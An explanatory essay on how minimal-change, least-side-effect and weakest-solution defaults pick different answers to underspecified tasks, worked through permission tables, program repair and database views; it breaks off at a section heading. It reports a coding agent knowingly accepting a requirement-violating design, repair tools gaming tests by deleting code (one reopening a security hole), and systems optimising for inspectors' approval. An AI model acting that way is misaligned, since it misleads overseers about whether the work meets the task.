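# When minimal change, least side effect and weakest solution recommend different answers to an underspecified task

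## What are the three defaults, and how can one task get three answers?

An underspecified task is one whose written requirement allows more than one relevantly different solution. Most everyday requests are underspecified. A request to stop a door from sticking, for example, allows a builder to plane the door, move its hinges or remove it altogether. The request goes well because the builder knows what doors are for and can ask if in doubt. A solver, meaning the person, program or AI system that has to produce the solution, may have no model of what the task's author wanted and no way to ask. It then has to fall back on a default, a fixed rule for choosing among the solutions that meet the requirement.

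Three defaults have long been used in computer science, and each can seem like the cautious choice. The minimal-change default picks the solution that needs the fewest or smallest edits to what is being modified, and tools that repair programs and databases commonly rely on some version of it. The least-side-effect default, used in automated planning and AI safety research, picks the solution with the fewest unrequested effects. The weakest-solution default, most familiar in control theory and logic, picks the solution that meets the requirement while ruling out as little else as possible. The defaults can recommend different solutions even for small tasks, although all three sound like advice to do what the author asked and leave everything else alone. A table of file permissions with twenty cells is enough to show the disagreement.

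### What makes up an underspecified task

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, offers a formal version of an underspecified task. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a planning problem as a triple ⟨Σ, s₀, S_G⟩. Σ lists the possible states, the available actions and the state to which each action leads; s₀ is the initial state; S_G is the set of states that count as reaching the goal. Any sequence of actions that leads from s₀ into S_G is a plan. This definition does not rank plans, so if a problem has more than one, it does not determine which to carry out.

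Tasks outside planning also have a requirement R, a starting point b, and a set S of all the solutions that meet R. A task is underspecified when solutions in S differ in a way somebody could care about. This excludes trivial differences, such as the name of a variable in code the user will never read.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps on a user's behalf. A teacher asks the agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The agent finds a price, the teacher checks it against the website, and the agent buys the tickets. On arrival the teacher owes a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. In the paper's terms, the price was task-valid, because it was correct given everything the teacher had written,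 but not user-valid, because it did not fit what the teacher knew and had not thought to mention. Greater skill would not have closed this gap, since even an agent that always finds a task-valid answer can return one that is useless to the user.

A task can be missing several kinds of information. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, a user asks an agent to return "the shirt I bought last week", but the purchase history shows several shirts, so the object is unclear. In other tasks the object is clear but the limits on what the solver may do are missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AM-Bench* that this second case is more treacherous. They took 48 tasks, including one about setting permissions on a directory, and wrote a complete version of each along with versions that blurred or omitted the goal, the context or the constraints. Over 20,160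 runs, unclear goals cut agents' task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

Some of that fall comes from the design of the test. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of constraints, including some the agent had no way of reading, and they placed restricted tools within reach. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. It does show that knowing an agent completed a task tells us little about how it handled everything the requirement left out, which is what a default has to govern.

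### Why a solver might have no model of the author

The solver could ask the task's author or guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider it untenable to interrupt a user over every such decision in a long task. The solver also can't count on the author to catch a bad choice afterwards. In the researchers' study, 48 people read AI-produced data analyses and rarely proposed specific alternatives to the AI's analytic choices unprompted. Guessing requires a model of the author, which will always miss some of the context.

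Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) also make a case, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, for deliberately building artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) without such models. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge outcomes, such as approval. They use "human model" to mean a model of those procedures, and their main worry is that a system will fit itself to human judgement at the expense of what that judgement is supposed to track.

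Suppose a system designs the transit network of a new city and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows nothing about its inspectors, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. If the system models them, it may have spent some of its search on making the design look good to them, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who has studied the material with one who has studied past exam papers. The same mark is weaker evidence that the second student knows the material. They describe this as the loss of an independent audit.

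Their other main argument is that an implementation error can do more harm in a system that holds detailed knowledge of human preferences than in one that doesn't. For example, accidentally reversing the sign of an objective about human welfare is much worse than doing so for an objective about solving puzzles, where the result is a system that fails at puzzles. Knowledge of people also makes it easier to manipulate them, and if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten what it cares about. Kumar and Garrabrant add two concerns that are more speculative, that a detailed simulation of a person might itself have moral standing and that it might contain agents with their own aims.

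Kumar and Garrabrant list work on measuring side effects among the existing research that does not depend on human models. The three defaults don't depend on them either, since a solver can apply any of them using only the requirement and the starting point. But Kumar and Garrabrant do not treat their case for avoiding human models as decisive. They grant that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, that nobody has shown how to make a system without human models very useful, and that a measure of side effects makes most sense for an agent acting in the real world, which will probably need to model humans anyway. They also doubt that any task is free of information about humans, since even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

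A system trained on human text has learned a lot about people whether or not its developers intended it, so few of today's AI agents lack any model of the author. Many repair tools, database engines and planners can fairly be described as having none. Treating an AI agent this way is an idealisation, but a useful one, because it isolates what a default contributes without the solver's guesses about the author.

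### Three ways to rank the same solutions

The starting point b has two sides that are easy to run together. One is a text, such as the source code of a program or a list of access rules. The other is what the text brings about: how the program behaves, who can open which file. Write P(x) for the set of things that solution x allows, P(b) for what the starting point allows, and Q for the set of differences between the two that the requirement asked for. The symbol Δ collects everything on which two sets differ, a backslash removes items from a set, and vertical bars count what remains. Each default then ranks the members of S by one number:

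- Minimal change: choose the x with the smallest edits(x), where edits(x) is the least number of edits that turn the text of b into the text of x.
- Least side effect: choose the x with the smallest effects(x) = |(P(x) Δ P(b)) \ Q|.
- Weakest solution: choose the x with the largest permits(x) = |P(x)|.

People who administer access policies know that the size of an edit can differ from the size of its effects. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes access control as a large matrix of who may do what, which modern policies replace with a few rules. An administrator who finds sensitive data on a public web page can change a rule and reload the page to confirm that the data is gone, but this doesn't show what else the new rule changed. The paper's tool, Margrave, compares the consequences of the old and new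 policies. In a test policy on university grades, a careless addition that gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty produced eight changes that newly granted access, four of them to the official grades that only faculty should assign. Counting the edited rules would not have revealed these changes.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change to the state that the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. A planner that describes states as lists of true-or-false facts can look for a plan that flips the fewest facts outside the goal. Klassen and colleagues also define a "change-minimizing plan", which leaves the final state as near as possible to the initial one. Despite its name, this is a version of the least-side-effect default, because the distance is between states of the world, not between texts.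 *Repairing Inconsistent XML Write-Access Control Policies* (2007) likewise seeks repairs "as close as possible" to a faulty policy and measures closeness by the permissions that the repair removes. From here on, "change" means edits to the text and "effects" means differences in what follows from the text.

Counting effects requires a baseline, a state to compare against. The simplest baseline is the state before the solver acted. Klassen and colleagues quote a well-known objection to it, that an agent that penalises every departure from the initial state will also resist changes caused by other people or nature. Classical planning assumes that nothing else changes the world while the plan runs, so the objection doesn't apply there, or to the file permissions below. In both cases, though, a solver can only count effects that its description of the world can express. If no fact in the list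 records whether the vase is whole, breaking the vase isn't counted as an effect.

In work on access policies, weakness has a precise counterpart in permissiveness. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, measure it by the number of requests a policy allows. They compare two policies by checking whether each allows a request that the other refuses. If neither does, the policies are equivalent. If only one does, it is strictly more permissive. If both do, the policies are incomparable, and a solver can rank them only by counting the requests each allows, which treats every request as equally important.

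Incomparable pairs are common in practice. Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older language model, 47 loose descriptions of access policies in plain English. Most of the policies it wrote were incomparable with the originals, meaning that each allowed something the original refused and refused something the original allowed.

### "Weakest" does not mean "good enough"

"Weak" is meant here in the logical sense, not as a synonym for "poor". One condition is weaker than another if it holds in every case where the other holds and in some further cases too. For example, "the door is shut" is weaker than "the door is shut and locked". A weakest solution meets the requirement in full and adds no other restriction.

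That is very different from settling for less. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies AI coding agents that do settle for less. Wang and Zhang take the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for accepting an option that seems good enough. They say an agent satisfices on a requirement when it has considered an implementation that meets the requirement, commits to another that does not, and accepts the substitute for reasons the task description does not support.

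In one of their cases, the task called for a function that repairs the failed fields of a record while preserving the sound ones. The agent considered applying new data only to the failed fields, but chose a design that could also overwrite the sound ones, calling this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests. Wang and Zhang identify four types of reason, one of which is a "lowered standard", the thought that a weaker version of the requirement will do. Unlike a lowered standard, the weakest-solution default keeps the requirement fixed and weakens everything the solver might have added to it, so it can never choose a solution outside the set S, whereas the agent did.

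Least effort is different from all three defaults. The weakest solution may take more work than the alternatives, as it does in the example that follows. Minimal change comes closer to least effort, but the smallest edit is not always the easiest to find, and a programmer can spend a day looking for a one-line fix.

### Five users, four files

An office has two guests, three members of staff and four files, F1 to F4. That makes 20 user-file pairs, each open or closed. An access rule has two fields, a group (everyone, staff or guests) and a list of files, and it allows everyone in the group to read those files. Rules can only allow access, so any pair that no rule covers is closed. At the start, the only rule allows everyone to read F1, F2 and F3, so 15 pairs are open and the five involving F4 are closed.

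The task reads "guests must not read F1". One edit adds a rule, deletes a rule or changes one field of a rule.

The requirement settles two of the 20 pairs and leaves the other 18 open. Rules apply to whole groups, so staff can have any of 16 combinations of files, and guests can have any of the eight that omit F1. That makes 128 permission tables that meet the requirement, four of which matter most.

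| Solution | Who can read what afterwards | Edits | Unrequested effects | Pairs permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone reads F2 and F3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | Staff read F1 to F3; guests read F2 and F3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| C | Everything is open except F1 to guests | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| D | Everyone reads F2, F3 and F4 | 1 | 8 | 15 |

Solution A makes one edit, removing F1 from the list in the existing rule. But that rule applies to everyone, so the three staff members also lose access to F1, which nobody asked for. Solution B avoids this by narrowing the existing rule to staff and adding a new one that lets guests read F2 and F3. It changes only the two pairs that the requirement mentions.

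To reach C, the solver changes the list in the existing rule to F2, F3 and F4 and adds a rule that lets staff read F1. Staff keep everything they had. All five users also gain F4, which none of them could read before, and those are the five unrequested effects. D makes the same change to the list and stops there. The staff's loss of F1 then comes on top of the five new permissions, for a total of eight. (The edit counts depend on how somebody happened to write the rules: with one rule per file at the start, B would take a single edit.)

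On the comparison that Vatsa and colleagues use, C is the weakest of the four because it is strictly more permissive than each of the others, so no counting is needed. B and D are incomparable because B allows three pairs that D closes (staff reading F1), while D allows five that B closes (everyone reading F4).

### Six orders of priority, four answers

A solver could use all three defaults by ranking them in one of six possible orders. With this lexicographic ranking, it chooses by the first default and uses each later one only to break any remaining ties.

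When minimal change ranks first, the candidates are the solutions that take one edit, since the existing rule violates the requirement and has to change. Adding a rule cannot help, because rules only allow. Deleting the existing rule closes everything. Narrowing it to staff takes F2 and F3 away from the guests, for four unrequested effects and nine open pairs. The remaining option is to replace the list of files with one that omits F1. Several solutions therefore tie on minimal change, and the next default has to break the tie. If that is least side effect, the winner is A, with three unrequested effects. If it is weakness, the winner is D, with 15 open pairs. The last default isn't needed in either case.

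When least side effect ranks first, the choice is B whichever default comes next, because only B has zero unrequested effects, meaning that every pair outside the requirement keeps its old value. Ranking weakness first always gives C, the only table that leaves 18 pairs open, which is the largest number possible. The six orders therefore give A, D, B, B, C and C.

A, B, C and D are all non-dominated, meaning that no other solution does at least as well on every default and better on at least one. Narrowing the existing rule to staff is dominated, because A takes the same single edit, has fewer unrequested effects and leaves more pairs open. Two compromises between B and C are also non-dominated: opening F4 to guests only (two edits, two unrequested effects, 15 pairs) or to staff only (two edits, three unrequested effects, 16 pairs). No lexicographic order selects either compromise, because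 neither ranks first on any default, though both tie for second on edits.

Discarding the dominated solutions cuts the 128 permission tables to six without assuming which default matters more. To get from six to one, the solver needs an aggregation rule, a general method for combining several rankings into one. A lexicographic order is a crude rule of this kind, and impossibility theorems like those in voting theory are an obstacle to a fully neutral one.

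### Why C looks wrong

C meets the requirement as completely as B does, because "guests must not read F1" does not mention F4. Most readers will still reject C immediately, since the author asked the solver to restrict access and the solver opened F4 to the whole office, including guests. That objection has to rest on something other than the stated requirement.

It comes fairly plainly from what people know about file permissions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles that computer security courses still teach (for example, Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). One is that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. They argue that if a mechanism wrongly refuses access, somebody will soon find out, whereas a file that is wrongly open may go unnoticed in normal use. This is a good reason to distrust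 C, but it relies on claims about users, secrets and the harm a leak causes, none of which appears in the requirement or the table.

Another of their principles, least privilege, is that every user and program should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Vatsa and colleagues describe the aim of writing an access policy similarly. The principle directly opposes the weakest-solution default, but a solver cannot apply it without knowing what the job is. Given only "guests must not read F1", the smallest set of privileges that meets the requirement is the empty one, so a solver that follows the principle literally will delete the rule and deny everyone all access.

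The same numbers could describe a restaurant, where the five people are diners, the four files are dishes, and a standing instruction lets everyone order dishes 1 to 3. Two of the diners have an allergy, so the task is to stop them from ordering dish 1. Solution C lets everyone order any of the four dishes, except that the two allergic diners can't order dish 1. Here C seems harmless, perhaps even considerate, while A seems overly strict because it takes dish 1 away from three people who could have eaten it. The counts in the table are the same as before, so a solver that has only the counts can't distinguish the restaurant from the office.

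Preferring B also assumes that the existing permissions are there because somebody wanted them, which is often true. But an author who wrote the task in a hurry, after finding that F1 contained salary data and should never have been on the list, would prefer A. An author who thinks of the list as a display with three places, where a new file moves in when an old one drops out, would expect D. C suits an office that intends to keep its files open and close only those somebody has flagged, where F4 was missing from the rule because nobody had got round to adding it.

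## Why can the smallest edit have the widest effects?

In the access-rule example, solution A removes the staff's access to F1 because a single rule opens all 15 user-file pairs, so changing one of its fields can change many pairs. Suppose the office instead kept a table with one entry per pair. The smallest edit that meets the requirement would then be to close the two entries that pair a guest with F1. This is solution B, so minimal change and least side effect would lead to the same answer.

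Minimal change and least side effect can disagree because one part of a text may produce several effects. A text can be much shorter than a full list of its effects only if it has such shared parts. People who write programs and access rules create them on purpose, because a value that appears once needs updating only once. But an edit to a shared part affects everything that depends on it. To change only one dependent, a solver has to add text that separates that case from the rest, which makes the edit larger.

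### One constant, ten callers

Suppose a program has a function that downloads a file and gives up after 30 seconds. The 30 is a constant on its own line, and the program cannot change it while running. Ten other parts of the program call the function. One of these callers fetches a nightly report from a slow server, and the task is "the report download must wait 60 seconds before giving up". Each line the solver adds, deletes or changes counts as one edit, and each other caller whose time limit changes counts as one unrequested effect.

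| Repair | Edits | Unrequested effects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the constant from 30 to 60 | 1 | 9 |
| Let callers choose a waiting time, with 30 as the fallback, and have the report's caller choose 60 | 3 | 0 |

The longer repair adds a waiting-time parameter with a default of 30 to the function's first line, replaces the constant with that parameter, and passes 60 in the one call that needs it. The other nine calls omit the parameter and still use 30.

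Minimal change and least side effect strictly conflict here, so there is no tie for a later default to break. The calling line contains no number to change, and an edit to the constant or the function affects all ten callers. Unless the download is short enough to write out on the calling line, no single edit can fix the report without affecting the other callers. A solver that ranks minimal change first will change the constant, while one that ranks least side effect first will make the longer repair. If the function had 100 callers, changing the constant would still take one edit but would have 99 unrequested effects, while the longer repair would still take three edits and have none.

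Changing the constant can still be right. If all the company's servers have become slow, the other nine callers need 60 seconds too, and the author will be glad the change applies to them even though nobody requested it.

Which repair counts as smallest also depends on the definition. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) distinguishes a global minimum, the passing patch with the fewest units of change, from a 1-minimal patch, which fails the tests if any single unit is removed. Both repairs in the table are 1-minimal, since the longer one no longer gives the report its 60 seconds if any of its three edits is removed, but only the constant is a global minimum. Finding a global minimum takes exponential time in general, whereas checking that a patch is 1-minimal takes one run of the tests per unit. A tool that looks only for a 1-minimal patch could return either repair.

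However, the 1-minimal standard can rule out solutions that limit side effects. In the access-rule example, solution B fails the standard because its added rule, which lets guests read F2 and F3, counts as surplus. Without that rule, guests still cannot read F1, so the requirement holds. Any edit whose only purpose is to preserve something the requirement leaves out is surplus for the same reason.

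### What each count can guarantee

Research on program repair often measures an edit by how much text it changes. *PAFT* (2026), which trains language models to make small repairs, removes comments, standardises the spacing and then counts the character changes between the faulty program and the patch. *SCOPE* (2026), which concerns programs for embodied agents such as robots, measures changes in behaviour instead. Its measure, η, is the probability that the old program P and the new program P′ interact differently with the outside world, given the same task, starting conditions and random events.

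This number limits the harm an edit can do. Two runs that look identical from outside either both succeed or both fail, so an edit can change the outcome only in runs that look different. If J(P) is the probability that program P succeeds, then |J(P′) − J(P)| ≤ η. The probability that the new program fails a task on which the old one succeeded is also at most η. For example, an edit that changes behaviour in 2% of tasks can turn success into failure in at most 2% of all tasks.

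The number of changed characters gives no such guarantee, because changing a single character can alter every run. But a large η doesn't prove that an edit is harmful, since an edit that improves every run also has an η of 1. η also depends on which tasks the program will be run on, so a solver needs to know or estimate that before using η.

### Two repairs of the same size

Program repair tools commonly use a set of tests as their requirement, each pairing an input with its correct output. A few tests leave most of a program's behaviour open, so repair is underspecified. D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh (2016), in *Qlose*, proposed choosing among the passing repairs by measuring how far each is from the original program in both text and behaviour.

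The tool measures syntactic distance in two ways, by the number of expressions that the repair changes and by the total size of the new expressions. Its semantic distance compares the original and repaired programs as they run. At each step, the tool records the current line and the values of the variables. The distance is the number of steps at which the two records differ, plus the difference in length between the two runs.

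Their main example is a program called FindC, which should report whether a character appears in a string at or before position k. The student's loop stops one position too early, so the program fails the first of three tests and passes the other two. Two repairs pass all three tests:

- Change the loop's limit from `j < k` to `j <= k`, so that it also checks position k.
- Keep the loop, but replace the comparison between the current character and the one sought with `c == '?'`, which asks only whether the character sought is a question mark.

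The repair to the comparison passes the tests because they all happen to search for a question mark. In that case, the program now returns "true" as soon as the loop starts. If it searches for any other character, it always returns "false", even when the character is there.

| Measure | New loop limit | New comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions changed | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the new expression | 3 | 3 |
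| Semantic distance | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 12 |

All of the semantic distance of 8 comes from one test, which searches for a question mark in "aba?gc". The original program goes through ten recorded states and the program with the new comparison goes through four, a difference of six. Two of those four states also differ from their counterparts in the original run, which brings the total to 8. With the new loop limit, the run is identical to the original.

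FindC differs from the shared constant because its two repairs tie on both syntactic distances. A solver can therefore rank minimal change first and still get the better repair by using behaviour to break the tie. The tool also ranks minimal change first. It minimises the number of expressions changed, and only then the sum of expression size and semantic distance. In a strict conflict between minimal change and behaviour, this order would favour the smaller edit, however far its effects spread.

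The semantic distance also measures less of a program's behaviour than its name suggests. D'Antoni and colleagues calculate it only on tests that both the original and the repaired program pass. Both FindC repairs return the correct answer on those tests, so the 8 reflects only a change in how the program reaches its answers. Here that change is a good clue that the program will go wrong on other inputs, but a repair that reached every correct answer by a faster method would also score badly.

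The researchers tested the tool on 11 faulty programs of four to ten lines, most of them student submissions. Using only syntactic distance, it found the desired repair for six programs. Using only semantic distance, it also found six, produced undesired repairs for four and ran out of time on one. Using both distances, it found the desired repairs for all 11, including two that it had not found with either distance alone.

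This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from 11 tiny programs and no independent judges. The researchers decided which repairs were "desired" by reading each faulty program and inferring which algorithm its author had probably meant to write. The score therefore shows that the combined distances agree with a human guess about intention, and a solver without a model of the author lacks that kind of knowledge.

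*Program Repair via Direct State Manipulation* (Hu, Evavold and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows how much the method depends on the tests. It uses a program that should return the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in an array. Qlose was given a single test, in which the array 9, 5, 4 should give 5 but the program gave 1. It changed the last calculation from `max - min` to `max - min + 4`. That edit changes one expression but adds 4 to the answer for every array, including those the program had handled correctly. Qlose could not calculate a semantic distance because the original program had failed the only test, which left no test that both versions passed. It needed two more tests to find the right repair. Hu and colleagues proposed letting the user correct a variable's value partway through a run, which helps because it gets more information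 from the user.

Results on larger programs give some support for using both kinds of distance. *S3* (Le, Chu and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that ranks candidate repairs by how close they are to the original in text and behaviour. The tool correctly repaired 22 of 52 bugs in small programs and 20 of 100 in large ones. Angelix, an earlier tool that tries to preserve the original text, repaired 7 of the bugs in small programs and 6 of those in large ones. The difference can't be attributed to the ranking alone, because the new tool also restricted which expressions it considered and searched them differently.

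One of their examples, a bug in the Closure compiler, contrasts with FindC. The developer's fix changed `<` to `<=` in one part of a three-part condition. Angelix replaced the whole condition with a single comparison, which passed the tests but discarded two of the original checks. The correct repair was closer to the original than Angelix's in both text and behaviour, so both defaults would have selected it. Le and colleagues based their ranking on the expectation that this is often the case.

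### Repairs that delete what they should fix

If a feature produces a wrong answer in one test and no other test uses it, removing the feature is often the quickest way to pass. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that three prominent repair tools of the time, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, had almost always done this. The tools generated candidate patches and accepted those that passed the tests. Earlier papers had credited GenProg, for example, with fixing 55 of 105 defects in real software.

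When Qi and colleagues reran the patches, many did not pass. Those patches had appeared to pass earlier because some of the original test scripts checked only whether a program exited normally, not what it output. The team then examined the patches that did pass.

| Tool | Patches examined | Passed every test | Equivalent to one deletion | Defects correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
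| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

"Equivalent to one deletion" means that the patch had the same effect as removing one statement or block of code, or as inserting a command that exits a function or program early. Some patches looked more complicated than that. The study does not directly test the minimal-change default, because the tools were not searching for the smallest edit. But it shows how often a single small edit was enough to satisfy the tests, and a solver that put minimal change first would choose that edit.

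In libtiff, a library for image files, a check against numerical overflow contained a mistake. The patches removed the whole check, which brought back a security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs, such as decompressing non-empty files. These programs still passed the tests because the tests did not cover those jobs.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, to see how much the other tools' more elaborate methods contributed. Kali found patches that passed every test for 27 of the 105 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. Three of Kali's patches were correct, at least as many as any other tool had produced. Deletion is therefore sometimes the right repair, and the human developers had also fixed two of those three defects just by deleting a conditional statement.

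Better tests eliminated the bad deletions but did not lead to correct repairs. When the researchers corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the faulty patches and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The researchers suggest that the tool's search space may have contained no correct patches for these defects, or that its search may have been too inefficient to find any.

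Counting side effects might not have helped either. If no passing test runs the deleted code, the semantic distance used in Qlose is zero, so removing the feature appears to have no effects. A solver can detect the loss only by comparing the programs on inputs beyond the tests.

These results come from program repair before language models took over much of the work. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that several recent models make the opposite mistake, rewriting far more code than the bug requires.

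### Least change and least surprise

The same question arises when two documents describe the same thing and have to stay consistent. A software team might keep a diagram of its program's classes and a set of tests for them. When somebody edits one, a tool called a bidirectional transformation updates the other to match. There are usually several ways to do this, and Macedo, Pacheco and colleagues argue in *Composing Least-change Lenses* (2013) that users may avoid such tools because they cannot predict which update the tool will choose. Their remedy is a principle of least change, which goes back at least to an unpublished 1998 paper by Lambert Meertens. He wrote that a tool "should change no more than is needed to restore the constraint".

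Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues (2016) argue in *On principles of Least Change and Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations* that the principle of least change can't settle which edit to make. In one example, a diagram marks certain classes as "persistent", and every class with that mark must have matching tests. A developer edits the tests for a persistent class so that its operations use a longer integer type, and the diagram no longer matches the tests. The developer probably expects the tool to change the integer type throughout the class in the diagram. But removing the "persistent" mark is a smaller edit that also restores consistency, because the class then needs no matching tests.

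Removing the mark is a single edit, however many operations the class has. It resembles deleting a faulty feature, except that it removes part of the requirement itself. Afterwards the tool will also ignore any future mismatch between the class and its tests, which someone comparing the diagram before and after could easily miss.

The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. Cheney and colleagues imagine two pots, the first empty and the second holding a pebble, and require the first to hold one. Adding a new pebble changes one pot, while moving the existing pebble changes both. But if pebbles are hard to make and easy to move, moving one could reasonably count as the smaller change. Software editors create the same ambiguity when one offers a complicated restructuring as a single menu command and another requires many manual steps.

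Even when people agree on the size of two changes, one may be more disruptive. A team will be more bothered by a change to a part of the design it thought it understood than by an equal change to a placeholder, and more bothered by a change to something it considered its own than by a change to something it shared. For this reason, Cheney and colleagues would rather aim for least surprise than least change. Surprise depends on what people expected, so it also differs from the number of unrequested effects. *What do Users Expect of Bidirectional Transformations?* (2020) argues that it is often unclear whether the formal laws proposed for bidirectional transformation tools capture what their users want.

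A defender of least change could argue that the tool uses the wrong measure of size, and that removing an important mark should count as a larger change than changing a number type. Cheney and colleagues accept that special measures could produce the desired results, but they don't find the approach promising. Such measures also give up much of what made minimal change attractive. If an edit counts as larger the more things depend on it, the solver is in effect counting side effects, and if it counts as larger the more people would mind it, the solver needs information about their preferences.

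Their own proposal is more modest. They give up on deriving the best update from the definition of consistency and look for a property that rules out unreasonable ones. The candidate they examine most closely is Hölder continuity. Let m be one person's document and n a colleague's, and let R(m, n) be the colleague's document after the tool has brought it into line with m. If the first person had written m′ instead of m, the two possible results for the colleague should satisfy

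d(R(m, n), R(m′, n)) ≤ C · d(m, m′)^α

where d is the distance between two versions of a document, and C and α are fixed constants. Put simply, a small change by one person should make only a limited difference to the other.

When parts are shared, even a limit on how much one edit can change elsewhere is hard to guarantee. Marking a class as "persistent" is a single edit, but the tool must then generate tests for each of the class's public operations, and a class can have any number of them. Cheney and colleagues therefore suggest guaranteeing good behaviour only within regions where it is possible. They expect the limit to hold as long as the set of persistent classes stays fixed. They also expect least change to work properly in that case, because the tool can no longer take the shortcut of removing a mark. When an edit crosses from one region to another, the tool should alert the user,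 who can then check or confirm the update.

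## Why can avoiding side effects require a larger change?

Avoiding unrequested effects tends to add edits. A solver can make several narrow edits where one broad edit would meet the requirement, or it can cause an effect and then undo it, like a robot that cleans a floor it has just dirtied. The choice between narrow and broad edits often comes up when people delete data through a database view.

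### Deleting a row that nobody stored

A database view shows the result of a query over the database's tables and stores no rows of its own. To delete a row from a view, a solver has to delete rows from the tables until the query no longer returns that row, and there is often more than one way to do that.

*On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) studies two ways to choose which stored rows to delete in order to remove a row from a view. In the source side-effect problem, the solver deletes as few stored rows as possible. Despite its name, this is a form of the minimal-change default, because the stored rows are what the solver edits. In the view side-effect problem, the solver removes as few other rows from the view as possible, which is a form of the least-side-effect default.

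One of their examples has two tables, one listing each user's groups and the other listing the files each group can read. Suppose an office also has a table of active users and a view showing which files each active user can read. John is active and belongs to groups g1, g2 and g3. Groups g1 and g2 each give access only to file f1, and g3 gives access to f2 and f3. The task is to remove the row (John, f1) from the view.

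| Deletion | Stored rows deleted | Other view rows lost |
|---|---|---|
| John's row in the table of active users | 1 | 2 |
| John's memberships of g1 and g2 | 2 | 0 |

Buneman and colleagues use "witness" for a minimal set of stored rows that produces a view row. The row (John, f1) has two witnesses, one for each group that gives him the file, so the solver has to delete at least one stored row from each. John's "active" row belongs to both, so deleting it is enough. But it also belongs to the witnesses for (John, f2) and (John, f3), so deleting it removes those rows too. The solver can avoid this side effect by deleting John's two group memberships instead, since no other row in the view depends on them. It has to delete both because each membership belongs to only one witness.

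The difference can be as large as the database allows. If John could read f1 through 50 groups, removing his access without side effects would mean deleting 50 rows, while deleting only his "active" row would still be enough to remove it, however many other files he lost access to.

### Where the two counts can conflict

The conflict depends on two features of John's view. The view joins tables by combining rows that match on a shared column, so each view row depends on several stored rows. It also drops the column that names the group, so two separate routes to f1 produce a single view row. Buneman and colleagues' proofs imply that neither feature alone causes a conflict.

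If a view drops columns but doesn't join tables, only one set of stored rows has to be deleted, and deleting it affects nothing else in the view. If a view joins tables but keeps every column, each view row has a single witness. Deleting any one stored row from that witness is enough, so the solver can choose the one whose deletion removes the fewest other view rows. In both cases, minimal change and least side effect therefore lead to the same deletion. They can conflict only when a view combines joins with dropped columns or with a union, which merges the results of several queries into one list.

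Sometimes every deletion has a side effect that the solver could avoid if it were also allowed to add rows. Suppose Mary is another active member of g3, and the task is to remove (John, f2). Deleting John's membership of g3 also takes f3 from him, while deleting the row that gives f2 to g3 also takes f2 from Mary. If the solver may add rows, it can remove John from g3 and give f3 to g1, where he is the only member. This takes two edits instead of one, but has no unrequested effects on the view.

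### Finding each answer

The two defaults can also differ in how hard they are to apply. The tables behind John's view form a chain, in which active users share a column with memberships, and memberships share another with file access. Buneman and colleagues show that for any such chain, a solver can find the fewest deletions efficiently by treating the stored rows as a network. The solver keeps only the rows that agree with the unwanted view row and links matching rows in neighbouring tables. Each path across the network is a witness, and the solver deletes the smallest set of rows that blocks every path. Both paths to (John, f1) run through John's "active" row, so the solver deletes that row.

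Avoiding view side effects is harder. Even without the table of active users, deciding whether some deletion would remove only the unwanted view row is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the database's size). For each group through which John can read the file, the solver has to remove either John or the file from the group. If it removes John, he may lose access to other files, and if it removes the file, other users may lose access to it. Whether each loss happens depends on what the solver removes from the other groups, so the solver can't decide about each group separately. With 30 groups, there are over a billion combinations.

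An approximate method would not avoid this difficulty. A method guaranteed to lose at most ten times the minimum number of rows would have to lose none whenever that was possible, and finding out whether it is possible is the hard part.

Buneman and colleagues show that, for views that join tables in more complicated patterns, finding the fewest deletions is also NP-hard, and even a close approximation is hard to find. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) later widened the class of views for which a solver can find the fewest deletions in polynomial time. For chains like John's, the difference in difficulty is a practical reason to minimise deletions in a large database, but it is not evidence that the author would like the result, in which John loses two files.

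### Choosing which view to protect

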